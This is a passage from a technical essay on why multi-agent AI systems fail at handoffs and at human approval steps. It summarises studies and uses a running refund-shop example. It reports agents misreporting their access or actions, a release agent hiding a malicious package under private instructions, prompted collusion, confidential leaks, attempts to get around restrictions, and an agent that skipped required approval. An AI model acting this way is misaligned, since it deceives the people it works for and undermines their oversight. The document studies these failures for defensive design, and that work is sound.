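| In ADK, an agent's reply carried the label for user input | No, both labels are valid |
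| In PraisonAI, agents kept using `example.com` instead of the domain they were given | No, both are valid text |
| In MAESTRO, systems returned empty answers | Yes, with a minimum length |
| In MAESTRO, systems returned wrong facts | No |
| In DPBench, agents deadlocked | No, they already chose from a closed list of four actions |

Typed messages therefore work well against faults of form and against some missing content. In Rehman and colleagues' data, the three categories that most plainly concern the format of messages or outputs contain 34 of the 944 reports, or 3.6%. Required fields would also have exposed some of the 140 reports about handoffs, lost context and inconsistent state, so the benefit is larger than 3.6%, but the published categories don't reveal by how much. (The categories aren't sharp either. The CrewAI report appears as a coordination problem in one place and a tool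 problem in another.)

Enforcement through MCP also has limits. It applies only when the handoff is itself an MCP tool call, and Hungerford found in tests that some development kits did not validate schemas faithfully.

A required `refund_method` field in the handoff would be more useful than a closed list of actions, since the intake agent would have to look for the answer. Given a choice of `pay_refund`, `issue_credit` and `ask_staff`, the pricing agent would still have picked `pay_refund`, because nothing in the summary ruled it out. The `refund_method` field should permit `card`, `store_credit` and `unknown`. Without `unknown`, constrained decoding would force an agent that hadn't found the terms to guess, and the guess would look as certain as a fact.

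### What a stronger model can fix

The evidence doesn't support Davis's contrast between structure and capability. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov came closest to testing the effect of structure alone. They gave five arrangements of agents the same model (Claude Opus 4.6), tools and prompt template, and had each forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction markets. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no statistically significant difference between any two arrangements. With only 100 questions, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

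The choice of model seems to matter. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's labels to runs by three newer models. Incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs with Gemini 3 Flash and in 94% with GPT-OSS-120B. The gap was wider in successful runs, where the rates were 14% and 50%. Ma and colleagues found that upgrading the model did not reliably improve accuracy, but this is weak evidence against upgrading. They compared only small and mid-sized models, and one of the more capable ones, GPT-5-mini, had the highest median accuracy at 81%.

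Liu's results, which include a recent model, GPT-6.1 Sol, suggest that the loss at a handoff depends on how hard the game is for the model. Each model lost little in games it could master within two attempts, had little to lose in games it couldn't learn at all, and lost the most in games between these extremes. A stronger model therefore handed over easy games well but lost information in harder ones. If developers give stronger models harder work, as they usually do, handoff failures may not become much rarer.

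A stronger intake agent would probably include "store credit only" more often, and a stronger pricing agent might ask about the payment method. But if the framework drops the message, or the pricing agent has no way to look up the sale terms, stronger agents can't make up for it and the software has to change.

The shop could also remove the handoff by using a single agent. *ToMAS* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents model each other's knowledge, cites several comparisons in which simpler designs generally beat multi-agent ones on the same budget. An agent that both read the complaint and computed the refund would have the sale terms, but it would also see the customer's text while setting the amount. That is a good reason for the shop to keep the two agents separate and focus on the record that passes between them.

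## Handoffs between agents that act for different parties

The intake and pricing agents work for the same shop. Suppose the shop wants its courier to pay for the broken $45 vase. The shop's claims agent writes to the courier's agent, which replies that the parcel was intact on delivery. The driver's doorstep photo shows that a corner of the parcel was crushed, but only the courier can open the photo.

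A principal is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts, and this exchange has two. Each agent has documents, credentials and instructions that the other can't see. The shop can rewrite its own agent's prompt but not the courier's. Both companies gain from a quick settlement, but one of them will lose $45. Each company logs only its own side, so nobody sees the whole exchange. The courier's reply could be a mistake, a careless answer or a lie, and the shop can't tell which from the message.

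### The A2-Failures experiment

Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied such exchanges in more than 2,500 recorded runs. Their 488 scenarios fall into eight families:

| Interests of the principals | Families, with number of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Shared | Legal work (224), data requests to a growing team (83), customer records (48), risk management (19) |
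| Partly shared | Software engineering (46), security incidents (10) |
| Opposed | Commerce (32), contract negotiation (26) |

Each agent ran in its own isolated container, with private files, tools, credentials and a written brief. It could reach the others only through a message hub, where it could list them, send messages and wait for replies. One lead agent submitted the final work. The harnesses, which are the programs that run a model in a loop, were Claude Code (with Opus 5 or Sonnet 5), Codex (GPT-5.6-Sol or GPT-5.6-Terra) and Cursor (Grok 4.6).

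The researchers evaluated each run in three ways. Logs recorded what each agent had done in its container. The researchers checked whether the final result was right by exact match, database state or a marking scheme. A separate judge then read each agent's messages for leaks, disloyalty to its principal, misrepresentation and failures to verify. The logs are essential because "I have no access" looks the same in a message whether or not it is true.

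### Twenty ways to fail

Software tagged events in the traces, and the researchers grouped the behaviours until the categories stopped changing. They then compared the most consequential tags with the logs. The result, A2-Failures, has 20 failure modes:

| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Discovery and delegation | Never contacting an agent that holds needed material; contacting it only if the task names that material; overlooking one's own capability; not using a peer's reply; changing the limits of a delegated task |
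| Grounding and consistency | Asking a peer about the wrong material; filing before a peer has replied; declaring a document missing without asking its holder; filing records that disagree; losing the link between an action and its authorisation |
| Verification | Not checking a claim at its source; treating a report of evidence as the evidence; noticing a contradiction and ignoring it; missing a conclusion that one's own records support |
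| Conduct and fidelity | Claiming actions never performed; disclosing private information; following a private instruction against the evidence; colluding; looking for a way around a restriction; acting on authority outside its valid period |

Seven of these have no counterpart in MAST, the taxonomy for agents in a single system.

In one web task, only one agent on a team could get online. Its built-in fetch tool failed twice, so it told the others it had no access, and the team scored zero. On another team, an agent in the same position tried a shell command and found the answer, and its team got full marks.

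A lead agent wrote a memo comparing market-share figures for an antitrust case. The memo listed an expert's report as "not reviewed because not provided", although a technical specialist on the agent's team had the report. The lead agent had not contacted any of its three colleagues, but its memo still scored 0.75 out of 1.

**Verification.** An escrow platform's agent had to decide who should get $428. The buyer and seller gave different tracking numbers, so the agent refused to pay the seller. It also refused to refund the buyer, because the seller said the parcel's postcode matched the order. The seller's own record had a different postcode, which would have justified the refund. The agent applied its policy correctly to what it had been told, but it relied on the seller's word about the postcode, which decided the refund in the seller's favor.

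**Conduct.** A release agent had private instructions to cover up a malicious software package. When a security agent asked for the file that would reveal the package, the release agent refused to share it. The security agent then filed "block" and the release agent filed "ship". The run scored 0.88.

### Agents ask when the task tells them to

In the legal scenarios, the researchers varied whether the task named the documents that each specialist held. Lead agents could access the list of specialists either way, but they tended to contact specialists only when the task named their documents. Lead agents in Codex sent no messages in 46 runs, and they didn't mention the other agents in any of those runs.

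Some of this silence may be reasonable caution. A lead agent in Claude Code declined to share privileged work with two colleagues because neither had asked for it. But asking whether a colleague has a particular document discloses very little.

The shop can easily fix the known cases by telling its claims agent to request the delivery photo before recording it as missing. That won't help with documents nobody at the shop knows about. Contacting more agents also creates a new problem, because lead agents in larger teams more often filed before everyone had replied.

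### Unchecked claims

Shekkizhar and colleagues found no trace in which an agent returned to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents did repeat calculations and compare claims with records they already had. In one security incident, an analyst's log contradicted the lead agent's choice of which machine to isolate. The analyst objected, but its final record still named the machine the lead had chosen in the field that the test scored.

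The study found no checks partly because of its design, since agents often couldn't open the files behind a claim. Tasks where they could have checked provide better evidence. In one web task, every peer had internet access, but the coordinator submitted an answer based on four news outlets without fetching any of the pages itself. The answer was right. The study doesn't separate the runs in which a check was possible, and automatic tagging may have missed some checks, so the count of zero doesn't show how often agents check when they can.

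When the answer depends on several agents, such a system can be less reliable than its least reliable participant, although the researchers conclude that it is only as reliable as that participant. If three peers are right 99%, 99% and 90% of the time, with independent errors and no checks, all three claims are right in only 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90 ≈ 88% of cases.

Agents verified each other's work when the procedure required it. In one release task, an agent had to compare a submitted model with a reference. It rejected the first version, and later versions passed. The shop could likewise require the photo before closing a claim. It could also ask the customer for a picture, which would be better evidence than a second statement from the courier.

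### High scores despite bad conduct

In a dispute over service outages, both agents filed the same $24,000 settlement and passed all ten outcome checks. But the supplier's agent had revealed its company's confidential findings about the cause of one incident. In the contract negotiations, 73 of 175 valid agreements had matching filings but missed possible joint gains.

Scores in the legal tasks depended mostly on the lead agent. Replacing it changed the score, while replacing the specialists produced about as many gains as losses. Longer documents also scored higher, regardless of how well the agents worked together.

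Outcome scores do reflect some of these failures. In one run, a shopping agent noticed that a merchant's claim of scarcity contradicted a public shipping record but gave up on the purchase anyway, and the run scored 0.33. But a reader can't tell from the score which agent failed or whom the failure harmed.

To judge an agent's conduct, we need to know what its principal wanted and what the rules allowed. An agent that hides its lowest acceptable price is doing its job, while the release agent that hid the file was not. The shop can check whether its own agent told the courier how little the shop would accept, but it can't check the courier's agent in the same way.

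Conduct also varied by model. In a simulated car market, the researchers prompted buyers' agents to collude. In one run, the judge scored the Codex and Cursor agents 9 out of 10 for collusion and both Claude models 1. No model colluded without such a prompt.

### How far the results apply to deployed systems

The study shows that capable models fail in these ways, but not how often a real business would encounter the failures. Shekkizhar and colleagues limit their claims to which failures occur. Nearly half of their scenarios involve legal work. Each company's models ran in only one harness, so the effects of model and harness can't be separated. Newer models may also do better.

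The findings on discovery and verification probably carry over best to real use, because those failures appeared in ordinary cooperative tasks. Several of the conduct failures needed a planted instruction to collude or hide something, and I expect such instructions to be rarer in practice.

Few companies seem to run comparable systems yet. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connected their agents. Customer-facing agents had narrow tasks, and those that handed work over passed on the full original context, which leaves less room for misunderstanding. Pactum's agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, but people still represent the suppliers.

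Similarly, more than 150 organisations support the A2A protocol, but Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, reports that only five of 22 AI firms use it. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* lists 421 providers that publish a capability listing for A2A, 258 of which conform to version 1.0, but publishing a listing doesn't mean that anyone else's agent uses it.

### What A2A specifies and leaves open

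The A2A protocol reached version 1.0 in March 2026. Ghumare's two-part guide for developers, *A2A v1.0* (2026), lists the four objects that the protocol standardises. An agent card describes an agent, a task tracks a piece of work, a message carries content between agents, and an artifact is the output of a task. The protocol assumes that neither agent can see the other's tools, memory or plans.

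The card is the capability listing. Leaving out the address, login details and supported formats, the courier's card might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Courier claims agent",
  "description": "Handles claims for damaged parcels",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "skills": [{
    "id": "damage-claim",
    "name": "Damage claim",
    "description": "Decides claims for parcels damaged in transit",
    "tags": ["claims", "damage"],
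    "examples": ["Parcel 5521 arrived broken. Please pay its value."]
  }]
}
```

Google Cloud's reference *Package lf.a2a.v1* describes skills as "largely a descriptive concept". From that description, the shop's agent learns that the courier's agent decides damage claims, but not whether it can open delivery photos or approve $45. A card can carry a digital signature, which shows that nobody has altered it since signing, but as Ghumare notes, the shop still has to decide whether to trust the organisation that signed it.

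| What the shop wants to know | What A2A provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim still pending? | Task states such as "working" and "completed" | Whether a working agent is making progress or is stuck |
| May this agent agree to $45? | Login requirements and a way to request authorisation | The most the agent may agree to |
| How does the courier know the parcel was intact? | Free-form metadata and optional extensions | Which source the agent used, and when |
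| Do both companies have the same settlement on file? | Identifiers for tasks and artifacts | Whether the companies' own records agree |

**Pending requests.** Shekkizhar and colleagues write that current systems can't tell a pending request from a deadlock. A2A's tasks partly solve this, since the shop's agent can look up a task's state or subscribe to updates. But the courier's agent may answer with a plain message instead of creating a task, and then the shop's agent has nothing to look up. The protocol also doesn't stop the shop's agent from closing its case while the courier's task is still running.

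An agent that needs approval can pause a task and ask for it. Under the specification, the pause itself grants no permission, and a credential supplied for one step doesn't automatically cover later messages. These rules reduce misuse of credentials, but the two companies still have to set the limits on a settlement.

Provenance is the record of where a claim came from. Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* reports that Eon, a cloud data company, found A2A's support for provenance too limited and wrote its own extension so that a second person could check an answer. Eon also needed to pass on the user's identity, because different teams used "active customer" to mean different things. It put the identity into the conversation's identifier, which worked because Eon controlled both ends. The shop and the courier would have to agree on such a convention first.

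The shop's and courier's agents can agree on $45 in their messages while the shop records a payment due now and the courier records a discount on next month's bill. In one of the study's negotiations over a cloud contract, the buyer's agent avoided this kind of mismatch by listing every term it was about to file, including the 12-month length and the 12% discount, and asking the seller's agent to object before either of them filed. The shop and courier could require this step for every settlement.

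### Controls across organisations

Reid and colleagues sort controls by who can apply them. One organisation can control all of its own agents, but controlling agents from several organisations requires an agreement and shared infrastructure. The open internet may have neither, so Reid and colleagues advise treating every unknown agent there as potentially hostile. The shop and its courier already have a contract, so they fall into the second of these three groups.

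The framework appeared two months before A2-Failures and has its own list of failures. Most of them have a close match in the later study:

| Failure in the framework | Controls for one organisation | Controls that need an agreement or shared infrastructure | Closest mode in A2-Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents understand a term differently | Structured handoffs, requests for clarification | Shared vocabulary, common message schemas | Records that disagree |
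| Malicious instructions spread | Input and output filters, fewer permissions | Monitored channels, labels for the origin of data | None, since the study excluded attacks |
| Deceptive bargaining | Human approval of large or irreversible deals | Rules of conduct, reputation records, verifiable claims | Claiming actions never performed |
| Agents exhaust a shared resource | None listed | Quotas, automatic cut-offs | None |
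| Collusion | Monitoring of messages and reasoning | Monitoring of prices across the market | Colluding |
| An agent leaves approved channels | A fixed list of permitted tools and services | None listed | Looking for a way around a restriction |
| Many agents act in unison | None listed | Transaction delays, automatic pauses | None |
| Nobody can trace who caused an outcome | None listed | Shared identities, signed and tamper-evident logs | Losing the link to an authorisation |
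| An agent makes an unauthorised deal | Human review of major commitments | Confirmation of terms by both agents, a cooling-off period | Changing delegated limits, acting on expired authority |
| Data reaches the wrong organisation | Separate context for each counterparty, placeholders for real values | A map of data flows, a joint incident plan | Disclosing private information |
| Harm is visible only across organisations | None listed | Incident reports, monitoring of the whole system | None |
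| Nobody has tested the agents together | Tests with simulated counterparties | Joint tests | None |

Reid and colleagues give an example of an unauthorised deal in which a purchasing agent is allowed to spend up to $20,000. Its company lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes a deal above the new limit. Checking again just before committing would prevent this, and the company can add that check on its own. A cooling-off period would also let the company cancel the deal, but only if the seller or the marketplace has agreed to one.

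None of the controls for work across organisations directly addresses an agent's failure to ask for a document. The closest is telling agents to seek clarification, but an agent that wrongly believes a document doesn't exist has no reason to ask about it. A shared vocabulary only partly solves the problem of conflicting records, because two companies can define "settled" identically and still enter different amounts.

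The framework presents these controls as options and doesn't test them together, so we don't know how much each would reduce failures. Signed logs and joint tests would cost far more than a $45 claim, unless the courier already provides them for all its customers. For a single vase, the shop would do better to request the photo, check its agent's authority before settling, and have both agents confirm the amount and method of payment before they file.

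## Human review as an interface

Reid and colleagues list human approval among the controls for large or irreversible deals, and the refund pipeline has had it from the start. A staff member gets a prompt that reads "Refund 4500 for order 7731?", with buttons to approve or reject. The approver works all day with an order database that stores prices in cents, so they read 4500 as $45. The customer deserves a refund, so the approver clicks "approve", and the payment tool sends $4,500.

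A reviewer has an interface, just as a tool does. The inputs are the proposed action, its consequences and the evidence for it, and the output is an approval, a rejection, an edit or a question. Reviewers also have limited time, attention and expertise. A reviewer who has run out of attention can still click "approve", so the pipeline may not get the error that software usually gives when it runs out of memory.

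### What an approval covers

The payment supplier treats an approval as proof that a person has checked the payment. The approver assumes that the pricing agent and the validator checked the amount before the request arrived, and so considers only whether the customer deserves a refund. Both assumptions are reasonable, but together they mean nobody checks the amount. A second approver with the same prompt might not help, because each approver could rely on the other to check the amount.

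The pipeline can also misread the approver's answer. If the approver notices the amount and clicks "reject", the pricing agent may conclude that the customer isn't entitled to a refund at all. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they answer permission requests from coding agents. They recommend that tools let people distinguish between denying one action and ruling out a whole approach. The shop could let the approver correct the amount or give a reason for the rejection. Questions also need somewhere to go. (Members of the Mars Climate Orbiter team noticed discrepancies before the loss but reported them only informally.)

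The approver's answer could be a structured record:

```json
{
  "order": "7731",
  "decision": "approve",
  "amount_usd": 45.00,
  "checked": ["customer is entitled", "amount matches charge"],
  "not_checked": ["earlier refunds on this order"]
}
```

The payment tool could then refuse a payment if the approval doesn't cover the amount or if the amount differs from the one approved. This makes clear what the approval means, but a tired approver can still tick "amount matches charge" without checking.

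### Prompts that leave out the effect

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Problems with users' review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do (some reports had both problems). For example, the coding agent Codex asked a user to approve a dense shell script that only replaced one word in one file. Another command, `python3 setup.py`, looks routine but runs whatever code that file contains.

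Nobody reviewed anything under automatic approval, but Zhong and colleagues argue that users choose it to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session, so a badly designed review step can be the reason there is no review. Like the bug reports on handoffs, these counts don't show how often review fails in ordinary use. The reports also had other causes, with the model contributing to 168 and the software around it to 218.

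As a remedy, the researchers built YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes in a staging area. At the end of a session, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and commits or discards the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and needed fewer answers from the user. Agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 other tasks, which had hidden side effects. In the remaining 3, the changes were still in the staging area, where a user who noticed the problem could reject them.

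The shop can't undo a payment as easily as a file change, but it can show the approver a preview, which should come from the payment tool. If the pricing agent wrote the preview, it would probably read "Refund $45.00", because the agent treats 4500 as cents, and the approver would be even more confident in the wrong payment. Showing the raw order price next to the raw refund wouldn't help either, since both would read 4500. A preview from the payment tool would show "$4,500.00 will leave the shop's account" next to "The customer paid $45.00".

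Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much such information helps. They assigned 80 volunteers to four interfaces, 20 to each. Every volunteer judged 12 proposed actions, six of which broke a restriction the user had set.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
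|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted reduction of 7.9 points has a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Even with the best interface, reviewers approved about a quarter of the forbidden actions.

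Better prompts also have drawbacks. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 refunds a month, 50 of them wrong, and its staff perform like these volunteers. Moving from the short description to the best interface would stop about 15 more wrong refunds, but it would also block about 56 more correct ones and add nearly five hours of work. That is clearly worthwhile if wrong refunds are typically $4,500, but perhaps not if they are $5. This calculation is rough. Real staff might catch fewer errors, because half of the proposals in the experiment were forbidden, and people are probably less alert when nearly every request is fine.

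### Developers who check code but not actions

Some people review one kind of output carefully and approve another with little thought. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

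The 61% figure may overstate the problem. The survey asked about seven types of action, and the figure includes any developer who answered "often" or "very often" for at least one of them. Across all respondents, the share for a single type ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Approving a familiar, low-risk action quickly can also be sensible. The answers are self-reported, so they don't measure how many harmful actions developers approved.

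Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code) reported closer review of four types of action, including destructive commands and access to sensitive data. But among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This may be because developers in riskier or busier jobs both hear of more incidents and face more requests. Knowing about incidents seems unlikely to make people careless.

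Some developers may also supervise agents by watching them work and interrupting, instead of approving each action. Wu and colleagues cite Claude Code usage data in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Watching an agent can work well for code, which the developer can still change, but it works less well for a refund, because the money may be gone before anyone interrupts.

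Rules that users write in advance could reduce approval requests, but they don't remove the need for good review. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with approval of each action and with automated review. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Salerno and colleagues report that the users' own rules blocked less of this overreach than either alternative, and that people had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked.

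### Habituation or earned trust

People who approve similar requests every day may gradually stop looking at them. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this in reviews of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. They studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents. The reviews came from fairly popular open-source projects over about seven months of 2025.

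The researchers sorted the reviews into tenths by how much experience the reviewer had at the time. From the lowest tenth to the highest, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in reviewers' earlier periods to 13.5 hours in their later ones.

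The 14.5-point figure pools all reviews, so frequent reviewers may have a large influence on it. When every reviewer counts equally, the average approval rate rose 6.1 points, from 30.5% in reviewers' earlier periods to 36.6% in their later ones. 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% less approving, and 20% didn't change.

Habituation is one explanation. The other is that agents improved and reviewers were right to trust them more. Yu and colleagues made several comparisons to narrow down the cause:

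| Comparison | Result | Could better agents still explain the rise? |
|---|---|---|
| Size of agents' pull requests over time | Almost no change | Yes, code can improve without getting shorter |
| Pull requests by people in the same projects | Approval fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' work rose | Yes, only the agents may have improved |
| Reviewers who dealt with several agents | Approval rose by 8.7 to 9.8 points for each of three agents | Yes, developers updated all the main agents during 2025 |
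| Each reviewer's experience against the calendar date | Experience predicted approval and the date hardly did | Less easily |

The comparison with human work makes it unlikely that reviewers became more lenient about everything. But it can't separate habituation to agents from improvement in agents, because both would raise approval only for agents' work. The last comparison is the best evidence for habituation, since a general improvement in agents should depend on the date. However, a reviewer's later reviews always have later dates, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, which isn't much data for separating the two explanations.

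Yu and colleagues argue that the drop in comments also favours habituation, because reviewers with justified trust would approve more but inspect the code just as closely. However, a comment usually records something the reviewer found, and an equally careful reviewer would find less in better code. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (correlation −0.56), but this would be expected under either explanation. The longer delay doesn't show which explanation is right, because it includes the time a pull request waited before anyone opened it.

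The study therefore gives good evidence that reviewers' behaviour changed, but only weak evidence that they became careless. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. Reviewers may also have become careless even as the agent earned their trust, and review can become a problem even when that trust is earned. Suppose 10% of an agent's proposals are wrong and a reviewer catches 90% of those, so errors get through in 1% of all proposals. If the agent improves until only 2% are wrong, but the reviewer relaxes and catches only 40% of those, errors get through in 1.2%, and the shop sends slightly more wrong refunds even though the agent makes a fifth as many errors.

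In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the stronger claim that overseeing agents wears down the skills that oversight requires. They draw on decades of automation research, which found that operators who rarely intervene become worse at it, and on newer evidence that people lose practice at tasks they hand to AI. Much of this evidence comes from other settings, so it is unclear how quickly someone approving refunds would lose these skills. But an approver who never calculates a refund could plausibly forget which sale terms change the amount. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, which for the shop might mean calculating a few refunds by hand each week.

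### Instructions that leave out a constraint

People also pass incomplete messages to agents. Suppose the shop's manager learns that a batch of vases is arriving broken and writes, "Refund everyone who reported a broken vase." Twelve customers have reported one, and the shop has already sent replacements to three of them. The manager assumes these three shouldn't get a refund as well but doesn't say so, and the agent prepares twelve refunds.

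Misunderstandings like this seem to be common. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% had intervened because an agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. 57% said they would like agents to check in when instructions are ambiguous. Such a check-in wouldn't be enough for the vases, because nothing in the manager's instruction looks ambiguous.

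Constraints that arrive late also cause trouble. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) discusses a 2025 experiment in which Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models. Spreading an instruction over several messages instead of giving it all at once lowered performance by 39% on average. The models made assumptions early and often kept them after a later message contradicted them. Those models are now old, and the experiment didn't involve agents whose tools could reveal a mistake, so the loss may be much smaller today.

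Agents can also lose a constraint that someone has stated. Zhong and colleagues found 38 reports in which the model ignored an instruction. In 28 of them, the software had dropped the instruction from the model's input when shortening a long session. To prevent this, the software should store binding constraints separately and supply them again before each consequential action.

Jarmak recommends replacing a long series of corrections with one current specification that lists settled requirements and open questions. Test results and completed actions go in a separate record. This helps an agent distinguish what it must do from what has already happened, but the specification will still omit any rule that nobody thought to write down.

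To catch a constraint the manager didn't state, the agent should describe the consequences of the instruction before it acts. "I will refund everyone who reported a broken vase" only repeats the manager's words. "I will send 12 refunds of $45, a total of $540, including 3 to customers who have had replacements" gives the manager a chance to notice the problem. The agent can write the second version only if it can see the replacement records and has a reason to check them. A standing list of things to look up before any refund, such as earlier refunds, replacements and sale terms, would give it that reason.

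### Returning control in the middle of a task

An agent may also start a task and then ask a person to finish it. Suppose the payment tool times out at 5 p.m. on a Friday, and the agent messages an employee, "Payment failed. Please take over." The employee opens the message at 9 a.m. on Monday and refunds the customer $45 by hand. But the first payment had gone through, and the idempotency key doesn't cover manual refunds, so the customer gets $90.

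Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft for banks and their regulators, suggest measuring several parts of such a handover. They don't report results from real handovers, but the list shows what went wrong at the shop:

- **Trigger accuracy:** whether the agent asks for help in the right cases. It did so here, since it couldn't tell whether the payment had gone through.
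- **Time to acknowledgement:** how long it takes for someone to respond, which was 64 hours.
- **Time to competent control:** how long it takes until that person understands the situation well enough to act. The member of staff acted before reaching this point.
- **Information transferred:** what the person learns from the agent. "Payment failed" was wrong, because the result was unknown.
- **State preserved:** whether the task is still as the agent left it, with a record of what it had done.
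- **Actions during the delay:** what the agents did in the meantime, such as trying the payment again.

A better message would be: "I requested a $45 refund for order 7731 at 4:58 p.m. with the key case-812-refund. I received no reply and don't know whether the customer has the money. Look up the payment before sending another." The agent had all this information on Friday, and the software around it could fill in most of the message.

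The shop also has to decide what stops while the case waits. If the agents keep working on order 7731, a decision on Monday may come too late. If all refunds stop, one timeout delays every other customer's refund. Jarmak recommends that the rules for a handover state what pauses, which later actions are prohibited, what ends the pause, and how the system rejects outdated approvals. The pause should cover all payments on order 7731, including manual ones, until someone has looked up the result.

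The record should also include promises. If the intake agent has told the customer that the money will arrive by Saturday, the person who takes over needs to know. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends storing responsibilities and outstanding commitments alongside the technical state of a task, so that a failure leads to coordination instead of just another call to the model. At the shop, the handover would include the promised date, and someone could write to the customer before that date passed.

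### A review contract for the refund

A review contract states what the reviewer receives, what an approval covers and what happens afterward. The shop's version could look like this:

| Clause | In the refund pipeline | How the shop can test it |
|---|---|---|
| What the approver sees | The amount paid, the amount that will leave the account, the sale terms and earlier refunds | Compare the preview with the actual payout on a test account |
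| What an approval covers | Whether the customer is entitled to a refund, and the amount | Plant harmless errors of both kinds |
| Possible answers | Approve, reject with a reason, correct the amount, or ask the store manager | Track how often staff use each answer |
| Workload | A daily limit on requests for each approver | Track review time and missed errors as the day goes on |
| How long an approval lasts | One day, for this amount and this version of the order | Change the amount after approval and confirm that the tool refuses to pay |
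| What happens without an answer | The refund waits, and a second person gets the request after four hours | Measure the time to acknowledgement |

The approver must also be able to stop the payment. Jarmak's own approval queue did not ensure this, because missing components let scripts run without waiting for a person. The PocketOS agent had instructions to ask for approval but never did, and a better prompt could not have fixed that. The shop should reject a test refund and confirm that no money moves by any route.

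Ordinary statistics on reviewers are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Hsu and colleagues propose tracking how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. If the logs show that reviewers accept proposals by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings imply, which seems right. But a 1% rejection rate could mean either that the agent is excellent or that reviewers aren't checking its proposals. Yu and colleagues faced the same uncertainty. Reviewers can also trust an agent too little. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how developers review AI-written code, points out that this may lead people to reject useful work despite sufficient evidence. The shop should therefore have someone recheck a sample of both approved and rejected refunds.

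When an approver starts rejecting fewer refunds, planted errors can show whether the agent has improved or the approver has become less careful. Every so often, the software shows the approver a refund with a known mistake, such as $54 for a $45 order, and blocks the payment whatever the approver decides. If the agent has improved and the approver is as careful as before, the share of planted errors that the approver catches will stay the same. If the approver has become less careful, that share will fall.

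The test needs a fair number of planted errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. An approver who catches 16 of 20 has a rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. With 96 of 120, the interval narrows to about 72% to 87%. The planted errors should also resemble real ones in kind and difficulty, or the shop will learn only how well its staff catch obvious mistakes.

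Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors to test reviewers, but warn that any monitoring of reviewers is workplace surveillance and that people may start working to score well on whatever is measured. If the shop rewarded a high rejection rate, for example, staff could earn the reward by blocking correct refunds. The shop should tell its approvers that some requests are tests, and when someone starts missing errors, it should first consider a break, a change of task or a clearer prompt.

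## Interface control documents

The shop can write a review contract on its own, but the payment supplier hasn't agreed to it and may not know it exists. Spacecraft builders had this problem long before AI agents, because different companies build the parts of one vehicle. They usually solve it with an interface control document (ICD), which is agreed and versioned, and specifies what crosses a boundary and who must approve changes to it.

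### What goes into an ICD

*Training Manual for Elements of Interface Definition and Control* (Lalli, Kastner and Hartt, 1997) describes interface control documents (ICDs) for NASA engineers. An ICD records a design that both sides have accepted, and neither side may change it without the other's agreement. The document should be detailed enough for an engineer to tell from it alone whether the two parts will fit together, but it leaves out how each part works inside.

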